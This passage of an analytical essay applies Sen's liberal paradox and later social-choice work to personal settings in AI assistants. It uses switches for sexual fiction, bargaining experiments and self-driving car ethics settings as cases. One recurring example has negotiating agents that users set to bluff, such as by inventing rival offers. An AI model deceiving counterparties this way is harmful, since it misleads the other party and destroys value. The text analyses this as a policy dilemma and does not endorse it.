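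People can also gain under the rule by misstating their preferences, as Karni (1976) proved in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* with a story taken from Gibbard. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, they stay single. But if Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin waives his right to stay single and marries her. Edwin can also bluff, by pretending that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. If neither backs down, she marries the judge, which is the outcome both like least.

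Ben could bluff too. Suppose he really wanted his own switch off but cared more about having Ann's on. With honest rankings, the rule would select (off, off). If he claimed to want sexual fiction for himself, Ann would waive her right and he would get (on, off), his true favorite.

Karni also proved that the rule's choice can change when options it did not choose become unavailable. If Ben's switch can only be off, he cannot respond to Ann, so she keeps her right and the rule selects (off, off) instead of (on, off). This seems less troubling than the bluffing, since Ann has no reason to give anything up over a threat that Ben cannot carry out.

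Kelly (1976), in *Rights exercising and a Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, thought that Gibbard had people waive their rights too readily. According to Suzumura, Kelly proposed two corrections. First, a person should not waive a right merely because using it might leave them exactly as well off as before. Second, they should not waive it because of a setback they could repair by a further move, unless others could then undo the repair.

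Kelly believed that these corrections would make no significant difference to Gibbard's results. In a 1980 article, Suzumura proved that either correction alone brings the impossibility back. His example fits Ruth, who wants her writing style to match Omar's, and Omar, who wants his to differ from hers, if each is indifferent between their two worst states. Suppose they start at (casual, formal), with Ruth's style first. If Ruth switched to formal, Omar would respond by switching to casual, and (formal, casual) is exactly as bad for her as the state she left. Gibbard's rule therefore has her waive her right to switch. For the same reason, it has both of them waive all their other rights, so it accepts any of the four states. Under Kelly's first correction, they keep all of these rights, and every state is rejected in favor of another.

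The second correction has the same effect. After Omar switches to casual, Ruth can repair the damage by switching to casual too, which gives her a match. Omar can then return to formal, but this only takes them back to (casual, formal), where Ruth still has her right. Suzumura does not count such a return as a loss. Ruth therefore keeps this right, and by similar reasoning both keep their other rights, so again no state is left.

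Suzumura had some sympathy for Gibbard on the first point, because using a right takes a lot of information about other people and seems unwise if it gains nothing. He also doubted that a rule should have to protect preferences as conditional as Ruth's and Omar's. But when he let only people with unconditional preferences use their rights, and kept the second correction, the impossibility returned for groups of three or more. Gibbard's original rule remains consistent, but it depends on people giving up rights they might sensibly have kept.

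### Swapping control

In 1987 Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed that people exchange their rights. Ann would control Ben's switch and Ben would control hers. Both would welcome the swap because each cares more about the other's switch than about their own. Ben would then turn Ann's switch on and Ann would turn Ben's off, which gives (on, off) without either of them waiving a right.

Friedrich Breyer took up the proposal in *Can Reallocation of Rights Help to Avoid the Paretian Liberal Paradox?* (1990), and Suzumura rejected it. Suzumura argued that letting one person decide what another reads is paternalism, which a liberal may regard as the worst form of despotism. That seems too strong for a swap that both people want. But Ann consents only once and Ben keeps control afterward, so if she comes to hate the stories, she will have to ask him to turn them off.

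Suzumura's other objection is that the scheme can create new conflicts between rights. In his example, person 1 is decisive over the pairs {x, y} and {v, z}, and person 2 over {v, x} and {w, z}. The scheme lets them trade y for z, which turns {x, y} into {x, z} and {w, z} into {w, y}. The protected pairs {x, z}, {z, v} and {v, x} now form a loop of the kind behind Ruth and Omar's cycle. Ann and Ben would avoid this particular problem by trading whole switches, because that keeps every protected pair intact.

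### Sen's objections to the contract

Sen complained that in Gibbard's system the personal right always gives way to the Pareto principle. Chang answers that Ann's wishes about Ben override her wishes about herself only because she ranks them that way, and that a liberal should respect her priorities. This is a good defense of a contract that Ann signs, but it is less convincing for a waiver that someone else infers from her ranking.

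Even if Ann and Ben signed a contract, each would gain by breaking it, so someone would have to enforce it. Sen noted that in the book version, Mr. B may be unable to make sure that Mr. A reads the book after receiving it. Someone would have to watch him read. Mr. B's side would need enforcing too. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) pointed out that if Mr. B picked up the book a week later, the state would have to make him pay a penalty, and imprison him if he refused.

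Chang regards these as practical difficulties, which do not show that the trade would be undesirable if people could carry it out. Sen conceded this. But the means of enforcement are part of the outcome. Ann and Ben prefer (on, off) to (off, on) when everything else is the same, and their rankings do not show whether they would still prefer it if it came with inspections of what they read. If they would not, the enforced contract is no improvement for them.

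Sen also doubted that people would sign, because those who attach some importance to minding their own business might refuse even if the deal would make them happier. Chang replies that someone who refuses does not prefer the deal, all things considered, so the Pareto principle gives no reason to impose it. Sen resisted this by distinguishing what people desire from what they choose. On his account, Ann may desire (on, off) more and still decline to trade for control over Ben's reading. Whether she ought to sign is then a dilemma about her own behavior. Chang sees nothing illiberal in her signing, since Ben is willing.

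Chang is right that a liberal may sign, but someone who refuses doesn't always have the preference that this argument requires. Ann might refuse because she expects Ben to cheat. She would then still prefer (on, off) to (off, on), and the outcome would still be inefficient.

### Letting Ann move first

If there is only one copy of the book, Mr. A and Mr. B don't need a contract. Mr. A can choose first whether to read the book or leave it for Mr. B. If he leaves it, Mr. B will read it, which is the outcome Mr. A likes least. Mr. A therefore reads it himself, and both men prefer this to Mr. B reading it. The method works because Mr. B can't read the book if Mr. A does.

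Ann's switch doesn't affect Ben's. If she turns hers on first, he can still turn his on, and she ends up at (on, on), her worst state. If she leaves hers off, he turns his on and she gets (off, on). So she leaves hers off and gains nothing by going first. A company could imitate the single copy by offering sexual fiction to only one of them and giving Ann first refusal. But Ben's switch would then work only if Ann declined, so he would no longer have a personal setting.

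### Locking two switches

None of these papers is about AI assistants, so what follows is inference. A platform could enforce Ann and Ben's deal far more easily than a court could enforce a promise about a book. It could lock Ann's switch on and Ben's off at the same time, so neither would have to go first and trust the other to follow.

The lock would not have to be permanent. Suppose either user could cancel at any time, but canceling unlocked both switches. If Ann canceled and turned hers off, Ben would turn his on, leaving her at (off, on), which she likes less than the deal. Ben would also lose by canceling, so neither has a reason to do it. Suzumura similarly found that, with the same rankings, the efficient state can be stable without a contract when each person can predict the other's responses, although (off, on) can be stable too.

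But the platform controls only the switch. Ann could keep hers on and never ask for a story, which would do little to loosen her up. Ben could open a second account or use another company's assistant, and to stop him, someone would have to link his accounts and watch what he did elsewhere. Even an honest deal would require Ann to know whether Ben's switch is on. The company already stores that setting, but the deal would disclose it to the person who most disapproves, and many people would not want a colleague or neighbor to know that about them.

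Bargaining is harder still in larger groups. Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay each gain one point from having their own switch on. Dee loses two points if Eli's is on, Eli loses two if Fay's is, and Fay loses two if Dee's is. Each scores −1 if all three switches are on and 0 if all three are off. But no two of them can make a deal, so all three would have to agree at once. Dee, for example, wants Eli to turn his switch off, but she can offer only to turn off her own, which doesn't affect him.

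A million users form about 500 billion pairs, and some bargains would need far more than two people. If Ann offered to turn her switch on in return for a thousand users turning theirs off, each of them would prefer to keep theirs on while the others turned theirs off. If even one user had no view about Ann and Ben's settings, Ann and Ben's preference for (on, off) would no longer be unanimous, and Gibbard's rule would accept both (on, off) and (off, on).

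## When a rule for everyone does better than free choice

Thousands of users can hardly bargain with one another, but a company can change everyone's assistant at once by replacing a personal setting with a common rule. This can fix an inefficient outcome, though not in Ann and Ben's case.

### Why no common rule helps Ann and Ben

A common rule could turn sexual fiction off for both users or on for both. On a scale from 4 for a user's favorite outcome to 1 for their least favorite, free choice gives Ann and Ben 2 each. Turning the fiction off for both gives Ann 4 and Ben 1, and turning it on for both gives Ann 1 and Ben 4, so either rule leaves one of them worse off than free choice does. A common rule can't produce (on, off), the outcome they both prefer to free choice, because that outcome treats them differently.

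Common rules can contain conditions, as the rules for teenagers do, so a company might look for one that produces (on, off). It could ask all users whether they like sexual fiction and turn it on only for those who say they don't. If Ann and Ben answered honestly, her switch would go on and his off. But Ann could keep hers off by claiming to like the fiction, and Ben could get his on by claiming to dislike it. Each gains a point by lying, whatever the other says, so they both lie and end up back at (off, on).

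### Two negotiating agents

Now suppose that Gita and Hugo each have an AI agent, an assistant that can act for its user as well as answer questions. The agents buy and sell things, and they often bargain with each other. Each user can set their own agent to be honest or to bluff, for example by inventing a rival offer. Two honest agents find good trades quickly, which gives each user 3 points. Two bluffing agents distrust each other and miss some of those trades, so each user gets 2. If only one agent bluffs, its user gets 4 and the other user gets 1. Gita's points come first in the table:

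| | Hugo's agent is honest | Hugo's agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Gita's agent is honest** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Gita's agent bluffs** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A user who switches their agent from honesty to bluffing gains 1 point, whatever the other user chooses, and the other user loses 2 points. Both users therefore choose bluffing and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both agents were honest.

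This is Sen's cycle again. If each user is decisive over any two states that differ only in their own agent's setting, every state loses to another:

| State (Gita's setting first) | Loses to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (honest, honest) | (bluff, honest) | Gita's choice about her own agent |
| (bluff, honest) | (bluff, bluff) | Hugo's choice about his own agent |
| (honest, bluff) | (bluff, bluff) | Gita's choice about her own agent |
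| (bluff, bluff) | (honest, honest) | Both users prefer it |

But if the company sets a common rule that removes the bluffing option for everyone, Gita and Hugo get 3 points each instead of 2.

Sen's theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, and the games are nearly identical. Ann yields by turning her switch on, as Ben wants, and Ben yields by turning his off, as Ann wants. If both yield, they get 3 each. If neither does, they get 2 each. If only one yields, that user gets 1 and the other gets 4. Gita and Hugo's payoffs are the same, with honesty in place of yielding. But honesty is the same setting for both agents, whereas Ann and Ben have to choose opposite settings to yield. A company can therefore set every agent to "honest" without knowing anything about the users, but to make everyone yield, it would need to know what each user wants from the other.

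### The uniform-rule test

Suppose a company is considering a rule that gives every user the setting s. Let t₁, ..., tₙ be the settings that the users would choose for themselves, and let uᵢ be the points that user i assigns to an outcome. The rule makes everyone better off than free choice if, for every user i,

uᵢ(s, ..., s) > uᵢ(t₁, ..., tₙ).

The test uses the points only to rank the outcomes for each user. Honesty passes the test for Gita and Hugo, but neither switch position passes it for Ann and Ben. No rule can pass if even one user already gets their favorite outcome from free choice, so banning a setting never helps users who care only about their own assistants. The company also has to know what free choice would lead to. Ruth and Omar could keep changing their writing styles forever, so they have no settled outcome to compare with the rule.

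This test is hard to pass. In the earlier example of the flattering assistant, free choice left all three users with −1, and a ban would give each 0, so the ban passes. Now suppose the third user gains four points from flattery instead of two. This user still loses three points from everyone's flattery, so free choice leaves them with 1 and the ban makes them worse off. The ban still raises the total from −1 to 0, but it no longer benefits everyone. Among a million users there will nearly always be somebody like this, so a company that wants to defend a rule will usually need another argument for overriding the few who lose by it.

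Making honesty the default would not be enough for Gita and Hugo, because each could gain a point by switching to bluffing. The company might solve this by adding a third setting, under which an agent is honest with any agent that will be honest in return and bluffs with the rest. If both users choose it, they get 3 each. If Gita then switches to bluffing, Hugo's agent bluffs too and she drops to 2, so she has no reason to switch. This would achieve the same result as the rule without taking bluffing away from anyone, but agents would need a reliable way to check each other's settings.

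A company's rule also covers only its own customers. If Hugo's agent comes from another company and bluffs, a rule of honesty at Gita's company leaves her with 1 point instead of 2. She benefits only if the rule also binds the agents her own agent deals with, which may require an industry standard or a law.

### The dispute over self-driving cars

About a decade ago, researchers had a similar argument about self-driving cars. Such a car might have to choose between killing its passenger and killing several pedestrians, and someone would have to decide in advance what it should do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put such cases to US residents in six online surveys.

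Most respondents wanted cars to minimize deaths. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

They were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, and even those who pictured a family member rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But when respondents rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their family member, and 50 for one that would protect them and sacrifice the pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Programming that would kill the passenger to save ten people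 got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as programming for other people's cars, but only 33 as something to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any. In 2017 Gogoll and Müller concluded that society should adopt a mandatory ethics setting, the same for every car, instead of letting drivers choose their own. They acknowledged the general view that people would refuse to use a car that might sacrifice them, but argued that the mandatory setting was still in those people's interest because personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma.

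Some simple numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that N people all own cars, and that each unavoidable crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, picked at random from the N. A person's chance of dying in a given crash then depends on how the cars behave:

| This person's car | Everyone else's cars | Chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| protects its passenger | minimize deaths | 0 |
| minimizes deaths | minimize deaths | 1/N |
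| protects its passenger | protect their passengers | 10/N |
| minimizes deaths | protect their passengers | 11/N |

The four rows, from best to worst, correspond to Gita's 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each owner is safer with a protective car whatever others do, but if everyone has one, each person's risk is ten times what it would be under a rule that minimized deaths. The rule passes the test because everyone is equally likely to be on foot. Someone who always rides faces no risk when all cars protect their passengers, so the rule would make that person worse off.

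The surveys give only mixed support for such a rule. The test requires a choice between a world where every car minimizes deaths and one where every car protects its passengers, and Bonnefon and colleagues report no question that offered it. Their questions about the law come closest. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of a 100-point scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Some respondents may object to government compulsion more than to the setting itself. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that attitudes to such a new issue may not last.

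Buyers' reluctance matters because people who reject a regulated car can go on driving themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents, and they warn that a rule that put buyers off might cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, protective cars would cause 100, and cars that minimize deaths would cause 90. If the rule delayed the switch to self-driving cars by one year, it would cause 900 additional deaths. It would then save ten lives a year, so making up for the delay would take 90 years. A company that makes its negotiating agents honest runs a similar risk, because users who want to bluff may leave for a competitor.

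On the other side of the dispute, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explored leaving the decision to passengers, which they describe as both a task and a burden. Each car would have a knob for choosing among moral approaches, and the manufacturer would have to ensure that the car carried out the passenger's choice. The proposal does at least make clear who decided. That gives a court a starting point for judging whether a buyer who knowingly chose a car's moral programming is to blame for the harm it does, a question Bonnefon and colleagues raise. But pedestrians are the most exposed to the choice, and they have no access to the knob. If owners choose as they told surveys they would, the knob will also lead to the outcome that Gogoll and Müller wanted to prevent.

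*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* adds a third option to Gogoll and Müller's two, cars with no ethics setting at all, and defends it. It argues that both of the other options are bound to cause serious moral damage because they program a car to choose one human life over another. But a car without an ethics setting will still do something when a crash is unavoidable, and its owner cannot change what it does, so for the purposes of the test it also comes under a common rule.

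*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a combination of personal and mandatory settings, drawing on research into how the presentation of options affects what people choose. That research suggests that many people may never change a setting, even if they would gain by it. This is one reason to be less pessimistic about defaults than we would be from Gita and Hugo's numbers alone.

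Legislators have been more cautious than the philosophers. According to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Germany led the world in regulating self-driving cars with an act in 2021, but he calls the act's treatment of moral dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

### Experiments with agents that bargain

Gita and Hugo's points are invented, and whether real agents face the same dilemma depends on what a user gains by making an agent tougher. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then bargained with one another without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual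 goods.

Some employees had asked for a friendly agent, and others for one that would bargain hard and start with low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After allowing for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on sales or prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

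If toughness gains nothing, there is no dilemma for a rule against it to solve. But hard bargaining differs from bluffing, and these agents were dealing with colleagues' agents in a market that Anthropic had not designed to be adversarial. Other evidence suggests that a user's instructions do matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially depending on whom the agent represented.

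The choice of model had a clearer effect in Anthropic's market. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The employees hardly noticed the difference, and of the 28 who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

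Choosing a model could therefore create the same dilemma as bluffing. Suppose a stronger model costs $2 more per trade and shifts the price by $2.50 in its user's favor. If only one of two traders pays for it, that trader gains 50 cents and the other loses $2.50. If both pay, the price shifts cancel and each is $2 worse off than if neither had. A rule limiting everyone to the cheaper model would pass the test. The case for such a rule would be weaker if better models also found trades that others missed. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, though some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users.

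*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which studies agents that bargain over supply contracts for firms, separates these effects by whether an agent creates value, transfers it to the other side, or destroys it, for example through delay. The distinction between transferring and destroying value is crucial for a common rule. With each bluff, Gita or Hugo gains one point and the other user loses two, so one point disappears. If the other user lost only one point, two bluffing agents would leave both users with 3 points, the same as honesty, and the rule would gain them nothing.

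According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), similar total gains can conceal large differences in behavior. In the bargaining game it describes, language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of fairness. Agents that calculated the odds pushed hard for gains and often refused offers.

People can also benefit from how others use their agents. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three over colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, or a delegate that acted alone. All three ran on the same model, and players chose privately on each turn whether to use the help.

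Of the participants, 44% chose the advisor as their favorite, while only 19% chose the delegate. Yet the groups' combined gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. With the advisor and the coach, people often changed or ignored good proposals. The delegates also raised the gains of players who were not using one by 21.6%, because they made offers that were better for everybody.

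A person deciding whether to delegate has no selfish reason to consider this benefit to others, so free choice may lead to too little delegation, just as it leads to too much bluffing. But Zhu and colleagues did not show that a rule requiring everyone to delegate would pass the test. Some players may not gain even if the total rises, and players may care about control as well as chips. If Gita would rather make her own offers and earn a little less, the rule makes her worse off by her own ranking.

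To apply the test, a company therefore has to know what its users prefer, which even the users' own agents know only imperfectly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book and had an agent trade it for one they would like. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its user 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and that they traded well given what they knew. When Anthropic reran the market dozens of times, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

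### Agreeing that everyone should be treated alike

Users might agree that everyone should have the same setting and still want to make their own choices. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) proved a version of Sen's theorem for groups that accept or reject propositions instead of ranking outcomes. A person is decisive on a proposition if the group accepts it exactly when that person does. Under the *unanimity principle*, the group must accept any proposition that all its members accept.

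In their version of the book example, Lewd and Prude each own a copy. Lewd wants to read the book, and if he does, he wants Prude to read it too, because the thought of Prude's disgust adds to his pleasure. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd has been exposed to. Each man decides for himself whether to read the book, so the group accepts that Lewd reads it and that Prude does not. The group must also accept that if Lewd reads it, so does Prude, because both men accept this. That contradicts their separate choices.

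The same thing can happen with rights based on expertise. Suppose half of a committee are experts on whether carbon emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other half's, so every member rejects the prediction of warming. If the committee defers to its experts on both questions, it accepts two premises that together imply warming while unanimously denying that warming will occur.

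Dietrich and List proved when this kind of conflict is possible. Two propositions are *conditionally dependent* if accepting or rejecting one can, together with accepting or rejecting the other, contradict other propositions on the list, though neither judgment does so alone. If every pair of propositions on the list is conditionally dependent, no procedure can satisfy the unanimity principle, let two people each decide one proposition, and give consistent results for every combination of individual judgments. Otherwise, such a procedure exists.

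Although Dietrich and List do not discuss AI assistants, their theorem covers Ann and Ben once the list includes a proposition about equal treatment. Suppose each of them accepts whatever is true in their own favorite state. Ann's favorite is (off, off) and Ben's is (on, on):

| | Ann's switch is on | Ben's switch is on | Both switches are set alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | no | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
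| Required of the group | no | yes | yes |

Ann decides the first column, Ben decides the second, and unanimity decides the third. The bottom row is contradictory, even though everyone in the example is consistent and both users sincerely want everyone to be treated the same.

Ann and Ben agree less than it seems, because a yes or no leaves out their second choices. Ann wants the switches set alike only if both are off, and she would rather have (on, off) than (on, on). Ben would rather have (on, off) than (off, off). If a company took their agreement as support for a common rule, either rule would give one of them their least favorite outcome.

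Dietrich and List show that one suitably accommodating person is enough to avoid the conflict. If Ann wants her switch off and adopts Ben's view that his should be on, she can no longer accept that they should be set alike. If she instead takes no view about his switch, she still has to give up the demand for matching switches, because it would imply that his should be off too. Either way, she can accommodate Ben only by giving up her belief in uniform treatment. The same conflict can arise between two separate groups that are decisive only when their members agree, so giving Ann's group and Ben's group a model each would not avoid it.

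If nobody is that accommodating, the group has to give up either the unanimity principle or some of the rights. For private matters, Dietrich and List regard this as a choice between values. For expert rights, the choice also depends on which procedure is more likely to reach the truth.

Equal treatment can also mean that every user has the same options. Ann and Ben could both accept a rule that gives each a switch, and the rule would be consistent with whatever either then chose. But Gita and Hugo already have equal options in this sense, and both would be better off if neither could bluff.

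## Who decides which behaviors are personal

Gita and Hugo can bluff only because somebody made bluffing an option. Sen objected that a game form lists people's options without explaining why they have those options and not others. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura had raised this question themselves and called it important. Sen agreed, but Suzumura and Yoshihara point out that his own theory of rights didn't address it either.

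### Choosing the rules before playing

Suzumura and Yoshihara start with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The train company can choose between two sets of rules. Under free smoking, the smoker decides whether to smoke, and the non-smoker can stay or leave. Under the permission rule, the smoker may smoke only if the non-smoker agrees. From best to worst, the passengers rank the outcomes as follows:

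- Smoker: smoking alone, smoking with the non-smoker there, no smoking
- Non-smoker: no smoking, leaving while the smoker smokes, sitting in the smoke

If passengers may smoke freely, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves, but if smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and nobody smokes. Each rule gives one passenger their favorite outcome, so the Pareto principle gives no reason to choose one rule over the other. A company that offers sexual fiction similarly has to choose whether Ben can turn on his switch freely or only with Ann's permission.

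In Suzumura and Yoshihara's model, a society makes this kind of decision in two stages. It first chooses a game form, and people then play it and reach a Nash equilibrium. In the first stage, people rank combinations of rules and outcomes, because they may care how an outcome comes about. The non-smoker, for example, may value clean air more as a right than as a favor. Arrow had similarly observed that someone might prefer a distribution of goods reached through free exchange to the same distribution reached through government rationing.

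A procedure for the first stage combines everyone's rankings of these combinations into a social ranking. Suzumura and Yoshihara require it to meet versions of Arrow's conditions: it must respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and have no dictator. They also want it to select a game form with these properties:

- It has at least one equilibrium for every combination of preferences about outcomes, without anyone choosing at random.
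- Each person can rule out at least one outcome by their own choice.
- At least one of its equilibria is always Pareto efficient.

The first assumption is that everyone is self-interested. Given the same rules, people prefer the outcome they like better, and given the same outcome, they prefer rules that give them more power. Even then, any procedure that meets the Pareto and independence conditions for all such people must follow one person's ranking. If the procedure must also choose rules that stay in force whatever people later turn out to want, it chooses rules that let that person alone decide the outcome.

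Suzumura and Yoshihara avoid this result by assuming that everyone except one person, the potential dictator, always ranks rules that leave them powerless below rules that leave none of these people powerless, regardless of the outcomes. An acceptable procedure then exists. To find rules that suit all future preferences, they also assume that people ignore outcomes when they compare the remaining sets of rules.

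These assumptions exclude anyone who would give up all their say for good enough results, such as a user who would happily let a company choose every setting as long as the assistant gave excellent answers. Many users may feel this way about emoji, and that doesn't seem unreasonable.

More importantly, the requirements on the game form exclude an ordinary settings menu. Any menu that gives two users at least two settings each can end up with no efficient equilibrium, like Ann and Ben's switches, so the procedure can never select such a menu.

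The game forms it can select may look much less liberal. To prove that suitable game forms exist, Suzumura and Yoshihara construct one in which any person can force a particular outcome, x, but can guarantee nothing else alone. If x is (off, off) for Ann and Ben, Ann would force it because it is her favorite state, and Ben would end up with his least favorite. The game form still counts as liberal because Ben could have forced (off, off) too.

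The definition requires that each person be able to rule something out, but not that the matter be private. It does exclude some bad arrangements, such as letting one person name somebody else to decide everything, since nobody can then rule out anything alone. But both sets of rules for the train meet the definition. Even under free smoking, the non-smoker can rule out sitting in the smoke by leaving. Suzumura and Yoshihara acknowledge that a choice between two such sets of rules depends on how people rank them, and that the design of the procedure does not determine those rankings. They also describe their model as covering only the first assignment of rights in a fixed group, whereas a society revises its rights repeatedly. An AI company also revises rights repeatedly, and its users change between revisions.

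### Sorting behaviors by whom they affect

Gârbacea proposes a more direct approach, in which behaviors that affect other people are the same for everyone, while behaviors that mainly affect the user can be personal. Style, tone, length and format can be personal. Rules on factual accuracy and content that harms third parties are universal, whatever a user asks for. Value-laden topics, sensitive content and emotionally charged contexts fall in between, and a company may personalize these only if users can see what it is doing, control it and contest it.

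This is close to Mill's distinction between conduct that concerns only oneself and conduct that concerns others, and it works well for tone. If Ruth likes short, dry answers, no one else has to read them. But assistants also write things for other people to read, such as the casual reports Omar sends to Ruth. If every effect on another person counted, Omar would lose control of his own style. Gârbacea avoids this by asking whether the effects are *primarily* on the user, so somebody still has to judge how much effect on others is too much. Omar's case isn't hard, since people have always chosen the tone of their own letters, whether or not their readers liked it.

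Political slant is harder to classify because its effect can be negligible for each person and large in total. Suppose a million people use an assistant. A partisan setting gives its user half a point, but each person who chooses it makes public debate a little worse, which takes a millionth of a point from everyone, including that person. Each user gains by choosing it, but if all of them do, each ends up with 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, compared with 0 if nobody did. Someone who looked at a single user's choice would see no measurable harm to any other person, though it takes almost one point in total from the others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that effects on individuals accumulate into effects on society, and they list polarization among the risks.

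Gârbacea shares this worry. If everyone's assistant caters to what they already believe, people may lose the common knowledge that public debate requires. But treating everyone alike affects public debate too. Gârbacea cites research in which people who had used language models extensively wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. A rule that every answer must be balanced could therefore make people's opinions more alike. Both policies affect other people, so a company can't choose between them just by showing that one does.

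Gârbacea's solution is to let assistants adapt to a user's views while still exposing the user to others. Exposure to other views would be a common rule, and slant within that limit would be a personal setting. This would suit users who enjoy agreement but don't want to hear only views like their own. Someone would still have to judge how much exposure to require.

Gârbacea would require factual accuracy for all users, but under OpenAI's policy truthfulness is a default that users can explicitly override. OpenAI's policy seems better for a novelist who wants a character to argue that the earth is flat, because nobody is misled. But the character's argument could mislead thousands of people if somebody posted it as news. And a parent who tells an assistant to stop correcting their beliefs about vaccines may go on to make decisions for a child. The harm in these cases depends on what the user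 does with the answer, which the assistant often can't know. A company could leave requests for fiction to the user and still have a common rule against helping to deceive other people, but it would have to write that rule in terms of likely use.

Companionship poses the opposite problem because most of its effects fall on the user. Kirk and colleagues list a sense of emotional connection among the benefits of personalization, and dependency and unhealthy attachment among its risks. If only effects on others justified a common rule, users could decide how attached to become. Yet Gârbacea puts emotionally charged contexts in the middle group and wants universal limits on content that could harm users themselves. OpenAI goes further by not letting any user lift its rule against fostering emotional reliance.

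Such limits may be right, but they protect people from their own choices, so they need a different defense. Gârbacea offers part of one, arguing that an assistant that satisfies someone's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider what they want. Kirk and colleagues add that personalization based on inferences from behavior may not give people what they would endorse on reflection. This concern is a stronger reason to limit attachments that a company encouraged without asking than attachments that users deliberately chose.

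Companionship does affect some other people. If Ben spends his evenings talking to an assistant, his friends see less of him. This may hurt them much more than Ben's reading bothers Ann, but they have no right to his evenings. So sorting behaviors by their effects requires first deciding which effects give other people a claim. Gârbacea suggests settling the limits through transparent deliberation and decisions that people can contest, as legal systems do when people's values differ.

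### When people disagree about what is private

Deliberation may not settle the matter, because people can disagree about whose affair something is. *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (Chung, 2018) begins with the premise that collective choices in a liberal democracy must at least be consistent with everyone's basic rights. In Chung's model, people perceive the same act differently, so they disagree about what is private.

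Suppose Ivy and Jon have separated. Jon talks to his assistant about the relationship and wants it to remember what he says. He considers the memory feature a personal setting because the memories are of his own life. Ivy thinks the decision is hers, because the feature stores her medical history and her quarrels with her mother on a company's computers.

The definitions behind Sen's theorem are enough to show why this is a problem. For each person i, let Pᵢ be the set of pairs of states that i perceives as differing only in i's own affairs. Assume the following:

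- The rule for collective choice works for every combination of rankings and every list of available states.
- Each person is decisive over every pair in their own Pᵢ.
- At least one pair of states, x and y, belongs to two people's sets.

Let x be the state in which Jon's assistant remembers the relationship, and y an otherwise identical state in which it doesn't. If only these two are available, and Jon prefers x and Ivy prefers y, the rule can't select either, as in the case in Sen's proof where both people are decisive over the same pair. Restricting the Pareto principle won't help, because the argument doesn't use it. Respect for each other's affairs won't help either. Ivy could be willing to withhold her preferences about Jon's affairs and still insist on this one, because she doesn't think it is about his affairs.

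A company could instead protect a choice only if everybody agrees that it is private. No two people could then hold conflicting rights over the same pair, but anyone could take away another person's liberty by perceiving it differently. In a large population this leaves little protected. Suppose that each of 10,000 other people has a 99.9% chance of accepting that a setting is Jon's own affair. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them accept it is

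0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. Requiring only a majority would protect more settings, but it would leave the minority without something they regard as a right.

A company can sometimes reduce the disagreement by dividing the act into smaller parts. Jon's assistant could remember that he has separated and that he sleeps badly, but forget Ivy's name and diagnosis. Jon would probably accept this if he wants sympathy, but not if he is writing a memoir.

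### Developers, schools and countries

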